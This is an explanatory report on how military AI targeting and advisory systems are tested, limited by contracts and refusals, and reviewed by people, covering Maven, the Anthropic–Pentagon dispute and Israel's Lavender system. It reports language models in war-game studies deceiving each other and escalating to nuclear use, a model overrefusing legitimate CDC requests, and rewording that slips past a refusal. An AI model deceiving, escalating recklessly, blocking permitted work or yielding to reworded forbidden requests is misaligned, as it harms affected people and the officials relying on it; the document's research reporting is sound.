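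Targeting software needs a separate test of how often it proposes hospitals, schools and other protected sites as targets. These sites make up a small share of the buildings in any town, so a random sample of 500 buildings might include only three or four. Testers have to seek them out, especially confusing ones such as a clinic with no markings or a school in a former barracks.

The army also needs an error rate for the person and the machine together, because it will use them together. Nobody can calculate this rate from their separate error rates, partly because of automation bias. Testers can give the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone, and to analysts working with the software. The analysts should have the same time limits, screens and workload as in an operation. Testers also need to include enough cases in which the software is wrong to find out whether the analysts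 correct it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tester wants to show that software wrongly nominates fewer than 1 percent of protected sites. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials with no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

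$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this approximate 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. After 30 clean trials the bound is about 10 percent, so software that handles 30 hospitals perfectly in a demonstration could still get one in ten wrong. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials.

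Those 300 trials cover only the conditions in which they took place. If snow might change the failure rate, the tester needs another 300 in snow, and ten such conditions require 3,000. Even that test is slightly lenient. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent in all ten conditions, there would be about a 40 percent chance of completing all 300 trials in at least one condition without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 530 failure-free trials per condition, or 5,300 in total.

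Good software will often fail a test that requires a perfect run. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would need roughly 475 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1 percent. It makes sense to plan a larger test that allows a few failures and to fix its size in advance, because a tester under pressure could otherwise continue until the numbers look acceptable.

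Independent trials are hard to obtain. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over one hospital are closer to one trial than to 300, because software that misreads the roof in the first frame will probably misread it in the rest. The tester needs different hospitals, and images that the developer did not use for training. A small territory may not have 300 hospitals, in which case no test on its hospitals alone can establish the 1 percent rate. This is a good reason to protect them with a fixed block as well.

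The software only has to improve on what the army does now, and a tool that finds old photographs needs far less testing than one that nominates people. An officer might object, with some justification, that human analysts don't go through 3,000 trials before they start work, but an army can measure its current performance by giving analysts the same cases. At least one US test of Maven seems to have included such a comparison.

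### Maven's accuracy figures

According to the most often quoted figures, Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the first two figures, but for "objects" in general, and says the analysts worked with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

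The 60 percent figure probably comes from a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson from February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, which describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The date of the accuracy tests does not appear to be public, but they must be older than the report, so they describe a version of Maven from at least two and a half years ago. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that Maven is inaccurate today. No newer figures seem to be available, so Maven's supporters cannot cite one to show that it has improved.

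An earlier accuracy figure for Maven was higher. In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that after a week of trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. The difference doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the later tests involved different objects and probably used satellite images, and it is unclear whether either percentage accounts for false positives.

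The 60 and 84 percent figures still show why it matters how people and software are combined. Suppose the software finds 60 percent of real tanks and the analyst finds 84 percent. If both search every image and their misses are unrelated, they both miss about 6 percent of the tanks (40 percent of 16 percent), so together they find 94 percent. That figure is optimistic, because snow and camouflage can fool both of them. If the analyst sees only the images that the software has flagged, the two can't find more than 60 percent, and at the analyst's usual rate they would confirm about 50 percent, far fewer than the analyst would find alone. However, the second arrangement is the one that saves labour, since nobody has to look at most of the images.

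### When the theatre or the model changes

A test result applies only to the kind of cases the testers sampled. Another country has different vehicles, roofs and dialects, and its army may use different decoys, so the 3/n bound from trials in the old theatre no longer holds there. Maven's trouble with snow and tanks in 2022 is an example.

The overnight retraining that followed also weakened the old results. Retraining changes numerical weights throughout a model, so it may make the model better at recognizing tanks in snow but worse at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier. Strictly speaking, the testers would have to run all 3,000 trials again. A new data feed, different instructions to a language model, or a change in a threshold from seven to six also alters the system they tested.

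No army at war will wait months after each update, and in 2022 waiting would have meant keeping a model that didn't work. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update, run new trials in the conditions where the update was meant to improve performance, and have analysts check more of the output until enough results come in. The government should keep the old cases secret from the developer so that it can't tune the model to pass them.

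A White House budget office memo from April 2025 recommends using test data that the agency controls and that represents the conditions of use, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, a Purdue University study by Lugo and Davis (2026). The memo also supports performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment, but it sets no threshold at which worsening performance should trigger retraining. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office may treat a substantially changed model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs.

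Performance can also decline when the world a system observes changes, even if nobody has changed the software. Monitoring is meant to catch this. Suppose testing showed that 5 percent of a system's flags were wrong. Each week, experienced analysts could recheck 200 randomly chosen flags using the original images. If the error rate had not changed, they would find about ten wrong flags in an average week, and 20 or more in well under one week in a hundred. If they found 20, the unit would have good reason to stop relying on the system until someone found the cause.

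The analysts also need to recheck a sample of what the software did not flag, because checking only the flags would not reveal what it missed. The hardest part is finding out whether the software was right. After a strike on a vehicle, nobody may find out who was inside. If the unit then records all the dead as fighters, its measured false positive rate will be zero however bad the software is.

### Testing the advice of language models

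Testers can check whether a system has correctly identified a tank in an image, but they usually have no correct answer to compare against when the system advises a government on whether to escalate a crisis. Researchers have therefore studied how language models act in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act for imaginary countries. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other, reasoned about what the other side believed, and used nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give in.

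These results are a good reason not to assume that a commercial model will be cautious, or that sophisticated reasoning makes it so. They do not give an error rate for military advice, because the models were playing national leaders in a game with no real casualties, using a list of actions that the researchers had written. A staff officer is more likely to ask a model to summarise reports or compare three plans, and can reject what it proposes. A more informative test would give a model the same crisis many times with small changes of wording, give that crisis to officers with and without the model's advice, and compare the officers' decisions.

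### What a US program office has to document

The Pentagon buys much of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a process designed for short cycles of building, testing and release. Before full development begins, a program office must write several plans, including one for testing and one for later support. Lugo and Davis examined whether these requirements suit AI. They applied the rules to a hypothetical program that combines imagery, radar and signals reports to recommend targets to a human operator, and to an ordinary flight-planning tool. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the rules gave explicit guidance, partial guidance or none.

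Testing fared best, with explicit guidance. But the parts specific to AI, such as how to define acceptable performance when outputs vary, are in supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A program office that overlooks it could comply with the core instructions and still test a learned model as if it were a set of fixed rules.

Guidance on the other four concerns was only partial:

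- **Human oversight.** The pathway requires no oversight plan and has no review at which someone must verify that operators can supervise, override or switch off the system.
- **Support after release.** No fixed trigger tells a program office when to retrain a model or seek approval again.
- **Traceability.** No required record links each release to the data and model weights behind it. After a targeting failure, investigators might be unable to tell a software fault from corrupted training data.
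- **Training data.** The plans need not say where the data came from or how accurate its labels must be.

A program office could therefore complete all its mandatory documents without showing that human oversight works. This mattered little for the flight-planning tool, because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

The study is limited because one analyst made all the judgements, the targeting program was hypothetical, and a competent office may do more than the rules require. It is evidence that requirements are missing, but it does not show what any real program failed to do. Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory content on each of these points. This would help, though an oversight plan can easily become another form to fill in. A requirement to report how often operators corrected the software's errors in a realistic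 test would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's independent testers

Program offices want their programs to succeed, so someone else needs to check their tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does this for major US weapons. The director's office judges independently whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, as members of the armed services committees recount in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

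On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It then had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. It cites an internal review that found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The committee members complain that by May 2026 the department had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

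The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Staff at the testing office reported that they now oversee more programs, some in fields they do not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that civilian posts had partly recovered to 45 by September 2025, and GAO gives the same total for January 2026. The cyber team went from ten posts to five and back to nine, while the land warfare team went from 19 to four and then only to five.

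The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. Coverage is thinnest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, and its staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

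GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened. The review concerns weapons in general, and software that only recommends targets may never have been on the oversight list. The cuts still matter for AI because, Military Times reports, the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which sounds like where expertise in testing AI would be.

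Hegseth has defended the wider policy of speed by arguing that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious argument, because troops who wait two years for a perfect drone have to fight without one until it arrives. It works best for equipment whose faults become obvious in use. A unit will notice a jammed rifle but may never learn that its software mistook a farmer for a fighter, so skipping the test can leave the fault undiscovered.

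Outsiders also have less information now. The testing office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major weapons, but the committee members say all of them had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The members asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

### GAO's review of responsible AI

A second GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, deals with AI directly. It examines how the department applies its own guidance on responsible AI, including the 2020 ethical principles and the 2021 tenets. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

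GAO surveyed ten of these components about one AI project each. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets. But according to an NPR report, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

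GAO selected the ten projects, so the four-in-ten figure can't be generalized to all 378. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet how the system would be monitored. Identifying a risk is a good sign, since a team that looked properly would usually find some. The monitoring answers are still worrying, because a team that plans for monitoring late may find that the software does not store the data monitors need.

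The department's own plan is behind schedule too. In 2022 it set out 64 efforts to put responsible AI into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, as Military Times reports. That count doesn't reflect how much work each effort takes, and one of the first that the department completed only required components to name or hire a lead official. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The working council where components discuss problems with this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

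The official meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO notes that under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, it includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The division's mandate is both to test rigorously and to remove policy barriers, which three people will struggle to do for 378 projects.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations. NPR reported that it had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. There is more reason to doubt that the staffing needs will be met soon, because CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being restructured.

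## Limiting use through contracts and software

Testing may show that a system is reliable enough for only some tasks, and someone then has to limit it to those. A supplier can forbid certain uses in its terms, or train a language model to refuse them. The military can restrict what data the software can access and where it can send its output, and programmers can add fixed rules. All of these limits are set before the system runs, but different people control them.

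### Who can change a limit, and who would notice a breach

The usual position is as follows, though individual contracts vary.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Buyer and supplier, by agreement | The buyer, and the supplier if the contract gives it reports or audits | The term still binds the buyer, but the supplier rarely has a way to check |
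| Supplier's usage policy | The supplier, unless the contract fixes the wording | The supplier, if the software runs on its servers | The supplier depends on what the customer tells it |
| Refusals trained into a model | The supplier, by training another model | The user sees a refusal, but nobody may notice a forbidden request that the model answers | The refusals stay until the military replaces the model |
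| Access permissions | The network's administrators | Administrators who read the logs | The permissions work as usual, and the logs are secret |
| Fixed software rule | Whoever controls the settings, usually military staff or a contractor | Testers, and anyone who can read the logs | The rule works as usual, but outsiders cannot inspect it |

A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. It is weakest on classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows this for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security agencies. Anthropic can't view the Department of Defense's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't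 see the scores. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". An inspector inside the department could still use the scores to look for breaches if the department keeps them.

Training a model to refuse makes refusal likely but not certain, because its response depends on how a request is worded. It might decline to choose which of twelve men to kill, but agree to rank the same men by how well they fit a profile. It can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

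Model refusals are a particularly poor way to enforce rules about purpose. Mass surveillance can consist of a million requests, each for a summary of one person's messages, and each request looks like routine office work. The model processes one request at a time, and the request usually doesn't show how many others there are or whether a court approved them.

Access permissions can limit what a model does without relying on its judgement. Administrators might let a language model read intelligence reports but not phone records, or let it draft a target nomination but not add one to the target list. These limits matter most for agents, which choose their own next steps. But administrators can widen permissions as easily as they set them, and staff in a hurry will ask them to.

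Two past targeting errors show the uses and limits of fixed rules. The hospital in Kunduz that a US aircraft attacked in 2015 was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew sent headquarters the building's coordinates about a minute before firing, and nobody there realised that they matched an entry on the list. Software could have made that comparison at once, but it would have saved the hospital only if the crew had needed the software's clearance to fire. A no-strike block would not have prevented the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the databases that US officials used to check targets had the embassy in the wrong place.

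A compulsory approval step is also a fixed rule. The software withholds a fire order until a named officer approves it, which guarantees that someone pressed a button but not that they examined the evidence. Programmers could make the step more demanding, for example by requiring the officer to open the original image or by capping the number of nominations one reviewer receives in an hour. Either rule would slow down systems that armies buy for their speed, and there is little public evidence of which armies use such rules.

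### How Anthropic and the Department of Defense fell out

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

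That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required the any-lawful-use term in the department's AI contracts.

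Claude's use in a military operation made matters worse. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive had questioned this use while talking to one of the department's software vendors. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but defence officials began to ask whether they could depend on Claude during operations.

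On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

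Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new draft contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

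### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her case concerned a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The department justified its designation solely with a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government had since largely retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin found that the designation violated the 2010 law and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling still allowed the department to buy AI from other companies.

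The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive or subversive, as the words around it do.

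The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its policy because they considered different stages of deployment. Anthropic can't change a model that the department has installed, but it can train new refusals into the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found this possibility sufficient, even though the government had abandoned its claim about tampering after deployment. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they could find unwanted refusals, though they might miss a rare one.

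The courts disagree about the department's motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics, and on the two years in which the department had worked under the same restrictions without calling them a security risk. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that it had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin's explanation fits the original announcement better, because a worry about Claude failing in a weapon can't explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The contract dispute more plausibly explains the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which is narrower and covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for it.

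On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December 2026, so the designation stands.

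The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration of the department's classified work. Michael said on television on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but RedState's account of the appeal ruling lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

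### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with the fact that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss a software company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. If several suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to fight under a collection of private rules that no legislature had approved. If a model that helps defend a ship refused a request during an attack because of a company's policy, sailors could die.

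Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. This arrangement would give a company executive a say in an operation without responsibility for the result. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

All of this gives the department good reason to choose another supplier but much less reason to punish the first one, particularly as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

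Anthropic's case rests partly on expertise and partly on how few limits the law sets. The company that trained a model has seen more of its failures than the customer has, just as an engine maker knows the altitudes at which it has tested its engine. Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the White House has withdrawn the more specific limits of 2024. In practice, "any lawful use" means any use that the department's own lawyers approve, sometimes in opinions that the public can't read. A supplier that foresees a dangerous use, and finds no law against it, can reasonably refuse to provide its product for that use.

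The argument from expertise works much better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The department could test whether Claude can reliably select targets, and a better model might one day pass. But a better model would only make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mainly a political judgement about privacy, which a legislature has a stronger claim to make than a company does. But leaving that judgement to the legislature gives the public little protection until it acts.

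Neither position is enough for accountability by itself. Suppose a language model selects a van as a target, no person approves the choice, and the strike kills a family. If the contract allowed any lawful use, the commander and the department are plainly responsible, but only the department can find out what happened. If the contract forbade the use, investigators can check the facts against a definite rule, but the supplier would probably have learned of the breach from the news. Neither contract would help the family's relatives much unless someone outside the chain of command can read the prompts and logs. Congress could write the limit into law and give an inspector that access, which would meet the objections about elections and thin law.

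The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for other suppliers to set their own limits. Henderson warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially declared a threat to national security. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could even cover a company that can cut off its software for non-payment. The government may never use the power so widely, but a supplier deciding whether to build software that refuses some uses will take the possibility into account.

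### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI both accepted the department's terms. Yet OpenAI says its contracts contain much the same exclusions that Anthropic wanted. Its July 2026 statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rules out "mass domestic surveillance", "high-stakes automated decisions" and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

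These words are open to interpretation. A model that ranks targets for an officer does not "direct" a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a decision may no longer be "automated" once the officer presses a button to approve it. The exclusions would therefore probably permit most decision support, even when the human review is rushed. "Mass" has no stated threshold, so it might or might not cover a search of 50,000 people's location records for a few suspects.

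The statement is also OpenAI's description of its contracts, not their text. The clause OpenAI published when it announced its deal in February 2026 was narrower. It barred the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control in every case. The department can also rewrite the directive, which could weaken the limit without any change to the contract.

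This may explain why the department accepted OpenAI's exclusions and rejected Anthropic's. Canadian Lawyer reports that the department considered Anthropic's limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the same uses. A clause that only repeats existing rules places no new restriction on the department, but Anthropic's limits would have continued to apply if the rules had changed. Amodei dismissed the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a rival hours after losing the department's business.

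Outsiders know less about Google's and xAI's contracts, because neither appears to be public in full. Under the January strategy, new agreements with both companies should include the any-lawful-use term. Google had already changed its published principles in February 2025, removing a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. To find out whether either contract contains exclusions like OpenAI's, an overseer would have to ask the department for the text.

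Buyers can also ask suppliers what controls they have built in. In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent its buyers standard wording for this, according to The Vanguard USA, which relied on a report by DefenseScoop. Under the White House memo behind the wording, a company reselling another firm's model may have to disclose its own filters, fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The disclosures are meant to detect political bias, but they would also help a commander learn which requests a model is likely to refuse. The memo encourages agencies to follow it for national security systems but doesn't require them to, so it may not cover targeting software.

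### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A supplier can fail to notice a forbidden use even on its own servers, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. A few months earlier, after protests by employees, the company had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

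After the *Guardian*'s report, Microsoft began another review. It relied on its own business records rather than reading the stored material, because it promises customers privacy. The records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its other work for the ministry continued.

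Microsoft could act because the services ran in its own data centres. Anthropic could not have switched off Claude on a classified American network in the same way. But Microsoft had promised its customer privacy, so it knew almost as little as Anthropic would have about what the customer was storing. It acted only after journalists had obtained leaked documents and interviewed people from the unit. The withdrawal may also have done little for the people in the recordings. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report.

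## Reviewing recommended targets in combat

Contracts and fixed rules still leave most nominated targets for a person to accept or reject. When critics ask who decides, American and Israeli officials both point to this person. An overseer needs to find out what the person can see, how long they have to decide, and what happens to them if they refuse.

### What an adequate review involves

In the US military, several people normally handle a planned target before anyone attacks it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) summarises an account of the process by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, and planners turn the results into orders for individual units.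 Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) adds that staff have long used software to estimate blast effects and likely civilian harm.

The people who review a target check different things. The weaponeer works out which bomb will collapse a building, but both the weaponeer and the lawyer may trust a database entry that lists the building as a headquarters. Five people can therefore approve a target even though only one of them checked whether it was the right building.

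Suppose software nominates a house as the home of a rocket unit's commander. The reviewer first needs the material behind the nomination, such as the intercepted call or the photograph, and the date of each item. The dates matter because a phone's location can be out of date in minutes, while a bunker will be in the same place next year, though its occupants may have changed.

The reviewer also needs a second source that could have contradicted the first. If the man's risk score and a report on his rank both come from one intercepted call, a mistranslation of that call would corrupt both. An informant who knows him would be a source independent of the call. Evidence that clears him is harder to find, because it may be in material that nobody has read. The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence material.

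Someone must also find out who else is in the house, and check again shortly before the strike. An Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan district on 10 October 2023 killed 40 people, most of them women and children. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* recounts Amnesty International's finding that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor of the building but was out when it was hit.

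The lawyer should see the same evidence as the reviewer, including its weaknesses. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon also uses AI to evaluate whether attacking a target would be legal. Software could help by reminding a tired officer of a rule, but if it works from the database entry that produced the nomination, it will repeat any mistake in that entry.

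Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse without damaging their career. A refusal should stand unless a more senior officer overrules it in writing and takes responsibility for the strike. Otherwise, it is easier for an officer with doubts to approve the target and assume that someone later in the process will catch the error.

### What Lavender and the Gospel did

The most detailed accounts of review in wartime come from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The November 2023 report, which also describes the Sheikh Radwan strike, covers Habsora, or the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. It relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024, describes a second system, which marks people. Its main sources were six intelligence officers. Both groups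 spoke anonymously.

The Gospel's recommended targets include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day" during the 2021 war. A unit of several hundred officers and soldiers works on these targets. One member told +972 Magazine that the staff followed a checklist, had no time to look into a target deeply, and were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

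According to the same report, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day in the 2014 and 2021 wars and ran out of targets with military value within weeks, which limited the bombing. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the new war, Israel said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. Earlier that year, a senior officer had told the *Jerusalem Post* that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

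Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, according to Fortune (2024). +972 Magazine reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army relied on it almost completely during this period and did not require officers to check why it had chosen someone. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family.

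In the Lavender report, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. According to the report, the army knew at the time that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

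If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were listed wrongly. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The true share of civilians could be higher than 10 percent. The training data reportedly included civil defence workers, and if the army's checkers defined militants just as loosely, they would have counted some rescue workers as correct results.

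The 20-second check could not have caught most of these errors. It would show that Lavender had marked a woman, whom the army would not expect to be a fighter, but not that a man had the same name as a fighter or had recently acquired a fighter's old phone.

The length of the list is a poor explanation for the short reviews, because an army with hundreds of people in its targeting unit could have spent much longer on each name. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, the list would take 18,500 hours, which 50 people working 12-hour shifts could complete in 31 days. The army would still have had to check separately, just before each strike, who was in the building.

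### How many civilian deaths the rules allowed

The reviewers also worked under general permissions to kill civilians. One of +972 Magazine's sources said an order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised attacks on every target where the army expected five or fewer civilian deaths. Another said that in earlier operations he would get approval to attack a house with that rating only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

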